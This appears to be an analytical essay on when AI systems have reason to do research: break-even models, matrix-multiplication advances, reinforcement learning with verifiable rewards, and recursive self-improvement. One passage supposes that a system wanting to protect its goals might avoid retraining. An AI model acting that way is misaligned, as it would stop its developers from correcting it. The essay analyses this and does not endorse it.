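If research raises the controller's speed by a fraction g, the better technique saves a share g/(1 + g) of the working time. The research is worthwhile if the time saved on T days' worth of paint exceeds the d days the research takes. If ten days of research would double the controller's speed, the technique halves the time per unit, and the research is worthwhile if the factory will run for more than 20 days. If the same ten days would bring only a 1 percent gain, the factory has to run for more than 1,010 days.

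The controller may also care less about paint the later it arrives. Suppose its concern declines at a constant rate ρ, so that paint made t days from now counts for e^(−ρt) as much as paint made today, and suppose the factory never closes. Starting at once is then worth 1/ρ, and doing the research first is worth (1 + g)e^(−ρd)/ρ. Research pays if:

ρd < ln(1 + g)

For a ten-day project, the two conditions give these thresholds:

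| Gain in speed | Without discounting, the factory must run for more than | With no end date, the discount rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,010 days | 0.1 percent a day |
| 10 percent | 110 days | 0.95 percent a day |
| 50 percent | 30 days | 4.1 percent a day |
| 100 percent | 20 days | 6.9 percent a day |
| 900 percent | 11.1 days | 23 percent a day |

In the model, the controller also produces more if it does its research early. Over 100 days, it makes 180 units if it first spends ten days on doubling its speed, and 170 if it divides its time equally between research and production until the project is finished. Each day it delays starting the research reduces its output by one more unit. The exception is a technique that someone else is about to discover, which it may be better to wait for.

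The controller can use the same test to decide when to stop doing research. After the first project it has 90 days left. A second ten-day project expected to add another 10 percent would need 110 days to make up the time it took, so the controller should return to making paint. This assumes that the first discovery doesn't make the second quicker; research that speeds up further research can lower the threshold.

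Scale has a larger effect. Suppose there are 1,000 identical factories, and one controller does research while the other 999 keep working. All of them can then use the technique it finds. If the research takes ten days and raises output by 1 percent, it makes up for the lost production as long as the factories run for more than 11 days from the start of the project, compared with 1,010 days for a single factory. A company that runs thousands of copies of a system therefore has an excellent reason to look for a 1 percent improvement, even though a single system with a modest job may have none.

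### When the incentive disappears

A controller with nine days left has no reason to begin a ten-day project, however large the gain, unless it cares about what its successor achieves. Similarly, a system that cares only about answering the current question has a horizon of a few minutes. It may have reason to look something up, but little reason to spend those minutes improving how it answers questions in general.

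A small enough task removes the incentive to do research even without a deadline. If the controller has an order for W units and wants to finish as soon as possible, research helps only if W exceeds the same threshold, d(1 + g)/g. Suppose Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes one a day. It would finish on day 32 if it started at once, or on day 26 if it first spent ten days doubling its speed. If those ten days brought only a 10 percent gain, the agent would finish on day 40. If the agent doesn't mind when it finishes, extra speed has no value to it, though it might still want a method that wasted less wire.

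Tasks beyond the agent's present ability are an important exception. Suppose the order is for 30 units within 25 days, and a smaller delivery is worthless. At its current speed of one unit a day, the controller will certainly fail. If it spends ten days doubling its speed, it can make two units a day for the remaining 15 days and deliver exactly 30. Similarly, an agent that has to cure a disease nobody can yet cure gives up nothing by doing research first, since it can't make progress without it.

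If a research project succeeds only with probability p and otherwise leaves the controller's speed unchanged, pg replaces g in both conditions. With a 10 percent chance of doubling its speed, the controller needs more than 110 days for the research to be worthwhile, compared with more than 20 if success were certain. This threshold is lower if the controller can find out early that a project will fail. Suppose the first of the ten days always shows whether the rest will succeed. In nine cases out of ten, the controller then returns to work after one day. This lowers the threshold from 110 days to 29. Quick early tests could therefore give an agent reason to attempt projects that it would otherwise leave alone.

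Impatience makes research less worthwhile because the work comes before the benefit. At a discount rate of 5 percent a day, a ten-day project has to raise the controller's speed by about 65 percent to be worthwhile. At 1 percent a day, the required increase is about 10.5 percent. An agent that cares about the future as much as the present can still have reason to act impatiently. If it expects a constant 1 percent chance each day that someone will switch it off, and doesn't expect anyone to continue its work, it should weigh research much as if it discounted the future at 1 percent a day. A developer could therefore discourage a system from pursuing long research projects of its own by giving it small tasks and replacing it often, but only if the system had no interest in what its replacements did.

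### General techniques and particular facts

An agent that knows its future tasks can learn just what they require, but one that is unsure has to multiply the value of each piece of knowledge by the chance of using it. Suppose there are 20 equally likely kinds of task. One fact would save five hours on a single kind, while a general technique would save one hour on every kind. If the agent knows the fact will apply to its next task, the fact is worth five times as much as the technique. If it doesn't know which kind is coming, the fact saves an expected 15 minutes per task and the technique saves an hour.

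The research model gives a similar result. Suppose ten days of research would double the controller's speed on one kind of work that takes up 5 percent of its time. This would reduce its total working time by only 2.5 percent, so the research would save time overall only if the factory ran for more than 400 days. If the same ten days produced a technique that made all the controller's work 10 percent faster, the factory would need to run for only about 110 days. Techniques of this general kind include a better way to search through plans, a more reliable statistical method and a faster way to multiply.

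General techniques are often harder to find than particular facts, which can cancel their advantage. If the technique in the example took 40 days to develop, the controller would need more than 440 days to recover the time, and the narrower improvement would recover its own development time sooner. But the agent can often wait to learn particular facts until it needs them. If it can look up a solvent's boiling point when a batch requires it, it doesn't have to learn a hundred of them in advance. It can start using a better planning method on the next batch, whatever that batch contains.

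## How a discovery makes an AI system faster or cheaper

A faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, would help an AI system in almost everything it does, because matrix multiplication is the main operation in a neural network. In a typical layer, the computer multiplies a matrix of data by a matrix of weights that the network learned in training.

A theorem about matrices saves no time by itself. Someone has to turn it into an explicit algorithm, write a program that runs the algorithm well on real hardware, use the program for a large enough part of the total work, and deploy it. The speedup can disappear at any of these steps. A proof may show that a fast method exists without supplying it. The method may do fewer multiplications but move more data, which can cancel the time saved. A program may run twice as fast but perform an operation that takes up only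 1 percent of the system's running time. A company may install the program on only a few machines.

### Strassen's seven products

The textbook method for multiplying two matrices finds each entry of the product by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the corresponding numbers in a column of the second, then adding the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the product has n² entries and each entry takes n multiplications, so the whole calculation takes n³ multiplications.

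In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found that two 2 by 2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (w, x) and (y, z). In one common version of his method, the seven products are:

- p₁ = a(x − z)
- p₂ = (a + b)z
- p₃ = (c + d)w
- p₄ = d(y − w)
- p₅ = (a + d)(w + z)
- p₆ = (b − d)(y + z)
- p₇ = (a − c)(w + x)

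The top row of the answer is then p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂ and p₁ + p₂, and the bottom row is p₃ + p₄ and p₁ + p₅ − p₃ − p₇. This is not worthwhile when the matrix entries are single numbers, because Strassen's method uses seven multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions, while the textbook method uses eight multiplications and four additions.

The method is useful because a, b, c and the rest can themselves be matrices. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, explained to Quanta Magazine (2024) that a fast algorithm for small matrices also gives a fast one for larger matrices. A program can cut a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix into four blocks, apply the seven formulas to the blocks, and cut each block into four again. Every halving replaces eight multiplications with seven, so the number of multiplications for n by n matrices grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Xataka's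 *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* puts the count for 1,024 by 1,024 matrices at 1,073,741,824 multiplications with the textbook method and 282,475,249 with Strassen's.

That is 3.8 times fewer multiplications, but the extra additions cancel most of the saving. If the program keeps cutting until it reaches single numbers, it performs about 1.97 billion operations of all kinds, only 8 percent fewer than the textbook method's 2.15 billion. Stopping at 8 by 8 blocks and multiplying those with the textbook method reduces the total to about 1.10 billion, roughly half the textbook method's count. Both programs use the same theorem, so the difference comes entirely from the implementation.

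### From 2.81 to 9/4

Mathematicians measure progress on this problem by the matrix multiplication exponent, ω (omega). The number of arithmetic operations an algorithm needs to multiply two n by n matrices grows as a power of n, and ω is the lower limit of the powers that algorithms can achieve. Algorithms may come arbitrarily close to ω without reaching it. The computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that ω is at most 3, because the textbook method takes on the order of n³ operations, and at least 2, because any algorithm has to output n² numbers.

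Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of that name that used computer search to find a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Using Strassen's method twice takes 49. Repeated on blocks, the new method has an exponent of about 2.79, and for 1,024 by 1,024 matrices it needs 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Abraham Waksman had already brought the 4 by 4 count down to 46 in 1970, but his method can't be applied to blocks because it only works when the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and for matrices it generally does.

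An exponent of 2.79 was far from the record, since mathematicians had long since found ways to get below 2.4. Most of the later records came from Strassen's "laser method", which extracts many matrix products from a different algebraic calculation that takes unusually little computation. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) recounts that refinements of the method lowered the exponent to 2.371339 and then, in 2026, to 2.371177. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, even broad generalisations of the method can't get below about 2.3078, so there was little room left for improvement.

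OpenAI then announced a bound of 2.258 in September 2026 and lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in a preprint dated 2 October. It published the preprint with several hundred other results written by an internal model. The proof starts from the multiplication of polynomials instead of the laser method. It shows that suitable algorithms exist but doesn't construct them. On 30 October, the computer scientist Pass gave an explicit algorithm for matrices of whole numbers.

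A small example shows the idea he builds on. Suppose a program has to multiply one polynomial A by four others, P₁ to P₄, and each polynomial has two coefficients. Three multiplications are enough:

R₁ = A(P₁ − tP₂), R₂ = A(P₂ − tP₃), R₃ = A(P₃ − tP₄)

The program then adds R₁ + tR₂ + t²R₃. Multiplying by t or t² only shifts the coefficients, so it takes almost no computation. The middle terms cancel, which leaves AP₁ − t³AP₄. Since AP₁ has no terms above t² and t³AP₄ has none below t³, the program can read both off the sum. It then gets AP₂ from R₁ and AP₃ from R₂.

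So far the program has saved nothing, because each polynomial in brackets has three coefficients instead of two, which makes nine in all instead of eight. But with more polynomials a gap opens between the end of the first product and the start of the last, and Pass uses the gap to hold part of one more product. From c multiplications he gets c + 1 complete products and a useful piece of another. He repeats the trick in many variables at once and arrives at a rule like Strassen's for multiplying blocks, only much larger. Its exponent can be anything above:

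(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, which is already lower than the laser method's 2.371177. With c = 100 it gives 2.261, and the result approaches 9/4 as c grows.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) also confirmed the bound in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proving it for every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. They showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. For some oblong matrices, the same ingredients give a nearly optimal method. A program can multiply an n² by n matrix by an n by n² matrix in slightly more than n⁴ operations, and any method needs at least about n⁴ because the answer has n⁴ entries.

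### The claimed lower bound

The result of Amanov and colleagues left open whether a completely different method could beat 9/4. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page preprint with a claimed proof that none can, which would make ω exactly 9/4. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model had been working on the problem since the October release.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the argument as a proof by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows. The theorem depends on companion papers that OpenAI released on the same day.

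Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², had only shown that the number of multiplications must be at least a few times n², which leaves ω = 2 possible. Many researchers expected ω to be 2. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was less confident, but he was still astonished that anyone could prove ω greater than 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he says he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

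Much of the confidence in the result comes from Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

Reports differ on how much of the result Lean covers. Maier read the formal statement and found that it covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply but never divide. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports the same from OpenAI's documentation. But Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, writes that the formal result holds even when algorithms may divide. The disagreement matters little for the exponent, because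 Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions from an algorithm leaves the exponent unchanged over infinite fields. The preprint also claims that multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2. OpenAI has not formalised that claim.

Kasanmascheff also describes an AI-assisted audit, organised by Carlos Toledo, in which three proof checkers accepted the formal proof for algorithms without division. Maier, writing on 30 November, knew of no independent run of Comparator, a tool that confirms that a formal proof establishes exactly the intended statement. Both accounts may be right, since a checker can accept a proof without anyone running Comparator on it.

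In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun released a preprint arguing that ω = 2 over every field, which contradicts OpenAI's claim. He writes the matrix product as a limit of simpler formulas, then recovers the exact answer by interpolation, which reconstructs a formula from its values. OpenAI's claim currently has stronger support, because Kasanmascheff reports no comparable machine check of Sun's proof. If the Lean statement means what it appears to mean, Sun's proof contains a mistake.

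No specialist had published an assessment of the lower bound by the time Maier wrote. He considers the central part of the proof clearly laid out, but long, new and dependent on other new manuscripts. Aaronson assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is "correct barring information to the contrary". He bases this on the two companies' record, not on a reading of this proof. However, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October after someone found a sign error, although it had not formalised any of them. It seems reasonable to regard ω = 9/4 as very probably true, and to be less sure of the minimum for each particular size.

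### Why an exponent is not a running time

An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become larger without limit, not how long a particular multiplication will take. Speed in practice also depends on constant factors, memory access, how much of the work can run in parallel, and the design of the hardware, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026).

The constant factor alone is enough to make the new algorithms useless for present AI systems. Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constants are enormous. If a method takes C × n^2.25 operations and the textbook method takes n³, the new method is faster only when n is larger than C^(4/3). If C were a million, to pick a number for illustration, the matrices would need more than 100 million rows, and storing one of them at two bytes per entry would take 20,000 terabytes. With the same C, the new method would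 need matrices with almost 60 billion rows to be faster than a method that takes n^2.81 operations. The matrices in neural networks usually have thousands or tens of thousands of rows.

An algorithm with modest constants can still run slower than the one it replaces. Strassen's extra additions require the computer to read blocks from memory and write the sums back. AI chips also have circuits built for the multiplications and additions of the textbook method. Neural networks use numbers with few digits to save time and memory, and the extra sums and differences can increase rounding errors. A program that halves the number of operations might therefore save much less than half the time, or none.

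A true lower bound would still rule out one kind of gain. Ignoring constants, lowering the exponent from 9/4 to 2 would reduce the work on matrices with 10,000 rows by a factor of 10,000^0.25, or 10. If OpenAI's proof is right, no system will ever find that improvement, however intelligent it is. Knowing this has some value to an agent considering the search, because it can spend its time on something else.

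The bound doesn't rule out large improvements at practical sizes. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, the claimed minimum is about 3 million multiplications or divisions, and Strassen's method uses 282 million. The true minimum could be much higher than 3 million, since the claimed bound is weak for small matrices. Below roughly 600 rows, Bläser's older bound is stronger.

The bound also does not apply to methods outside its mathematical model, which requires an exact answer for every pair of matrices. A network that tolerates small errors can use approximate multiplication or numbers with fewer bits. If many weights are zero, a program can skip them. A designer can also change the network so that it needs fewer multiplications.

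### Faster programs without a new theorem

AlphaEvolve's most useful work on matrix multiplication did not involve the exponent. The system uses language models to propose changes to a program. An automated evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database stores the programs and determines which ones the models see in later prompts. When the score is a program's running time on a real chip, the search avoids the gap between theorem and implementation because it measures the implementation directly.

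One target was a kernel in Google's Gemini models. (A kernel here is a small program that performs one heavily used operation on a chip, and is unrelated to Lean's kernel.) The Gemini kernel divides a large matrix multiplication into pieces the chip can handle. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide it, which sped up the kernel by 23 percent and shortened Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, explains why the second figure is so much smaller. If an operation takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then:

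new time / old time = (1 − f) + f/s

The program therefore saves a fraction f(1 − 1/s) of the total. If "23 percent" means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, then s is 1.23, and a saving of 1 percent implies that the kernel took 5.3 percent of training time. If it means that the kernel takes 23 percent less time, the share was 4.3 percent. The share was roughly 5 percent either way, but "1 percent" is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent.

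This also limits the gain from further work on the same kernel. After the improvement, the kernel still took about 4 percent of training time, so making it instant would save only about 4 percent more. Speeding up all matrix multiplication could save much more. If matrix multiplication took 80 percent of training time, making it twice as fast would save 40 percent, and making it instant would save 80 percent.

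AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, another common operation in language models, by up to 32.5 percent. This is more than 23 percent, but Google DeepMind doesn't report the operation's share of total time, so it is unclear whether this speedup was more valuable than the Gemini improvement.

The saving for a whole company also depends on the fraction d of its computing that goes to jobs using the new program. The company saves d × f × (1 − 1/s) of its computing. If a fifth of Google's computing went to training Gemini, for example, the 1 percent saving would come to 0.2 percent of the total.

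Google's Borg system decides which jobs run on which machines, and a poor decision can leave part of a machine idle. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule for Borg that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide, without making any calculation faster. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025. It was easy to deploy because it is short, readable code that engineers can debug and whose behaviour they can predict, whereas a slightly better rule that nobody understood might never have been deployed.

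All these figures come from Google DeepMind itself. The gains are small, but they took little effort to find. The company says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. By the break-even rule for research in the previous section, a 1 percent improvement that takes 30 days to find must be used for 3,030 days on one machine to save as much time as the search took. If it takes three days to find, it must be used for 303 days, a total that thousands of machines together would reach almost at once. For a system that needs more computing power soon, this kind of search is therefore much more useful than trying to lower ω, even though lowering ω would be the greater discovery.

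### Chips and materials

A discovery about hardware takes longer to bring a benefit. AlphaEvolve suggested removing unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit. It wrote the change in Verilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits. The new version had to pass strict tests to confirm that it still gave the right answers, and Google then included it in an upcoming chip.

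The change can't improve the chips Google already owns. It takes effect only after engineers finish the rest of the design, a factory makes the chips, and technicians install them. Mistakes are also far more expensive. An engineer can replace a bad scheduling rule with the old one the same day, but a fault in a finished chip may force the company to manufacture it again.

Materials are harder still. Google DeepMind hopes that AlphaEvolve will help with materials science, but the system only works on problems whose solutions it can write as an algorithm and check automatically. A simulation can score a proposed insulator for a chip, but the score is only as accurate as the simulation. Someone then has to make a sample, measure it, find out whether it survives years of heat, and work out how a factory could produce it cheaply.

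Amdahl's law applies to research projects as well as to programs. Suppose a team takes 24 months to develop a material, spending three months on thinking and 21 months on seven equal rounds of experiments. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would shorten the project to 21 months. If it also chose the experiments well enough that the team needed only three rounds, the project would take nine months. Most of that saving comes from better predictions about which samples are worth making, and the system would probably need data from earlier experiments to improve those predictions.

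More laboratories would help where the experiments don't depend on one another's results. They wouldn't help much with a test that has to run for a year to show how a material ages, unless the researchers could reliably speed up the ageing. A system that cares only about the next six months would have no reason to begin even the nine-month project, but it might still have good reason to look for a better scheduling rule.

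## How solving problems trains the solver

The discoveries in the previous section help an AI system only once someone puts them to use. Solving problems can also improve a system directly, even if no one uses the solutions, because the system keeps the skills it gains.

Researchers call the main method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece partly at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Training repeats four steps:

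1. A person or a program poses a problem.
2. The model writes several attempts, often eight or sixteen.
3. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the successful attempts become more probable and the failures less probable.

One popular algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

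A problem's value as training therefore depends little on the value of its answer. A system that always fails to prove the Riemann hypothesis would learn little from trying, but it could learn something from a textbook problem that it solves one time in four.

Mathematics and code suit this method because a computer can mark millions of attempts quickly, by running a program against a set of tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. A model can reach the right final answer by luck, but this seems uncommon. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read a model's correct answers to 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. Lean, the proof-checking language, rules out lucky answers by checking every step, and it doesn't need the answer in advance.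 No program can mark a business plan as reliably, and testing a new paint may take months.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, a system built around Lean that combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. The team first adapted a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the paper published in Nature that November, puts the number of formal statements at 80 million. Even a mistranslated problem could serve as an exercise, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Each proof that Lean accepted went back into training, which prepared the model for harder problems.

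AlphaProof also trained during the 2024 Olympiad. It generated variations of a contest problem, tried to prove them, and learned from its successes until it could solve the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the problem and its variants replaced the 80 million general statements in training. If a problem concerned all whole numbers, for example, a variant might cover only even ones. Proving the variant can be useful practice even if that proof is not part of the final solution.

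AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of 4.5 hours, and people translated the problems into Lean for the system. The score alone doesn't measure how much the training during the contest contributed.

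### Absolute Zero

AlphaProof still began with problems written by people. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model both writes and solves its own problems. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, the model might have to predict the output for 5, find an input that gives 13, or write the program from examples. The system runs the code in Python to establish the right answer, and rejects a proposed problem if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs.

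The model also earns a reward for posing a good problem. If it then solves the problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, or zero if s is 0. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one the model never or always solves earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues want to reward the problems from which the model will learn most, but their formula measures only difficulty, so a long multiplication that teaches the model very little could still score well.

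The training raised average maths scores from 18.8 to 26.5 percent for a coding model with 3 billion weights, from 23.9 to 39.1 for one with 7 billion, and from 20.2 to 43.0 for one with 14 billion. Code scores rose by 3.6 to 5 points. Across both subjects, the 7-billion model averaged 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

These gains probably overstate how much the models learned. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The models had already learned from human text and code, but had little practice in answering questions. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model rose from 27.5 to 38.4 in maths, but its standard instruction-tuned version already scored 37.0. Training on self-set problems may have had much the same effect as ordinary tuning, though without the human examples.

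### Whether the skill carries over

Practice at mathematics would be of limited use to most systems if it improved only mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems in different ways. One version imitated correct solutions from a larger model. Another used reinforcement learning and saw only the final answers. The average scores, in percent, were:

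| | Maths | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.) The second column includes science, medicine, coding and planning, and the third includes conversation and following instructions.

About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4. Imitation raised it to 68.6, so the original model may have been bad at answering in the required form. Without that test, reinforcement learning still gains 9.5 points, compared with 0.9 for imitation. This is reasonable evidence that some skill carries over from maths, though less than the averages suggest.

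Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 publicly available models. Most of those that did well in maths failed to transfer the gain to other areas, but models trained with reinforcement learning transferred it more consistently than those trained by imitation. This is probably because reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and so changes its existing behaviour less. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns against concluding that such training produces general reasoning, because the learned reasoning helps much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers.

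Experiments in 2026 gave conflicting results about which subjects help with others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that maths training helped in all three other domains tested, but that training in those domains had no effect on maths or slightly harmed it. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training in any of four domains improved maths, while logic and puzzles mostly needed their own training. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and raised its ceiling on hard maths problems from 16 to 36 percent. The results evidently depend a great deal on the starting model and the choice of test.

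*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) distinguishes between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In its experiments, a preference for looking at a problem's structure carried over to maths, but accurate execution still needed practice in the subject. Maths training might similarly help a paint factory's controller break a scheduling problem into parts, but the controller would still need to learn how long the mixers take to clean.

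### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues argue that this training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves problem A 2 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 60 percent of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 1.5 to 30 percent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts has fallen from about 96 to 50 percent.

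Yue and colleagues found that, across several families of models, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, an untrained model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The untrained models could also generate the reasoning that the trained ones used. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

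A June 2026 study by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, weakens the conclusion. They followed individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had originally failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, which hid the gain in the average. The losses came largely from continuing to train on problems that the model could already solve. On two harder tests, between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training set, success on the first attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

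When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it outperformed the original on difficult tests when both had 256 attempts at each problem. But the gains from their finished method were mostly small. The largest, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, amounts to three more problems solved on a 30-problem exam. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently. 256 failures also don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 in a row.

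*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains why the two sides may be closer than they look. A long solution succeeds only if every step does. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, independently, it completes a 200-step solution about once in 1.4 billion attempts. A second model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in 13 percent of attempts. The second model needs no new skills, only greater reliability, to solve problems that the first will never solve in practice.

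Studies of what happens inside the models haven't settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training but present at the end. But *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two papers examine different features, so both could be right.

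The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' account of what most of this training does, but not the stronger claim that it can never extend the range of problems a model can solve. For many purposes, reliability matters most. A controller that must order resin today can't place 256 orders and keep the best. But in a search for proofs, Lean can pick out the one attempt that succeeds, so a model that is right less often but tries more varied approaches may be more useful.

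### Who gets the better solver

A deployed model's weights usually don't change as it works, so solving a hard problem one day doesn't make it more skilled the next. The developer may use the solution to train a later model, but the developer decides which problems to include, what to reward and which version to release.

The solver therefore has much less reason to practise than its developer has to train it, unless it expects later models to share its goals. But training can change goals as well as skills, so a system that wanted to protect its goals, as Bostrom expects many would, might prefer to avoid that training.

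A model that trains on the problem it is trying to solve benefits more directly from its own attempts. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept training an open model on a single research problem for 50 rounds of 512 attempts, at a cost of about $500 per run. They wanted one excellent solution rather than a good average, so they weighted an attempt with reward R in proportion to e^(βR). With β at 10, for example, an attempt that scores 0.2 higher than another counts about 7.4 times as much. In a competition to write a fast program for one type of chip, the model cut the running time to 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry.

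The model in these experiments benefits from its own earlier attempts, but only until the problem is solved. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the model "merely a means" to the solution and don't need it to be better at anything else afterwards. According to the commentary *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof's contest training was similarly temporary, and the changes to its weights applied to just one problem.

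Memory lets a system benefit from earlier attempts without any change to its weights. *h1* (2026) describes a theorem prover that keeps a working file between attempts and a summary of verified progress, useful lemmas and lessons from failures. AlphaEvolve likewise puts earlier programs into later prompts. *CURIO* (2026) points out that stored attempts improve what the model reads without training the model itself. The model has to find the right note each time, and a note about one failed proof may not help with the next theorem.

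Saved tools are more dependable, because a program works the same way whoever runs it. Suppose a system could spend two hours writing a script that saves ten minutes per use, and it would use the script five times a session. If the operator deletes its files after each session, writing the script loses 70 minutes overall. If the files survive, the script will have saved more time than it took to write by the end of the third session.

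Continual learning, in which a deployed system's weights keep changing with experience, would let the system keep the skill itself. Suppose a day of practice problems would make the paint factory's controller 1 percent faster. With fixed weights, that day would be wasted however long the factory ran. If the controller kept the improvement, practice would increase the factory's total output as long as it had more than 101 days left to run, even if nobody ever looked at the answers.

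## Whether gains from AI research compound

A system that keeps what it learns can use it to learn more. I. J. Good made the best-known argument about where this could lead in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that people would never need to invent anything else.

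Good gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but doesn't say how long that would take. If each design takes ten times as much work as the last, and each machine works only five times as fast, every step takes twice as long as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection. An intelligence explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something that better machines can't supply.

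### How quickly one doubling follows another

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, put the argument in a simple model. They hold the hardware fixed and suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software. Software efficiency doubles when the same hardware can do twice as much research, either because it runs twice as many copies or because each copy is more capable. If E is the cumulative research effort, meaning all the work so far, then in suitable units:

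software efficiency = E^r

The exponent r is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

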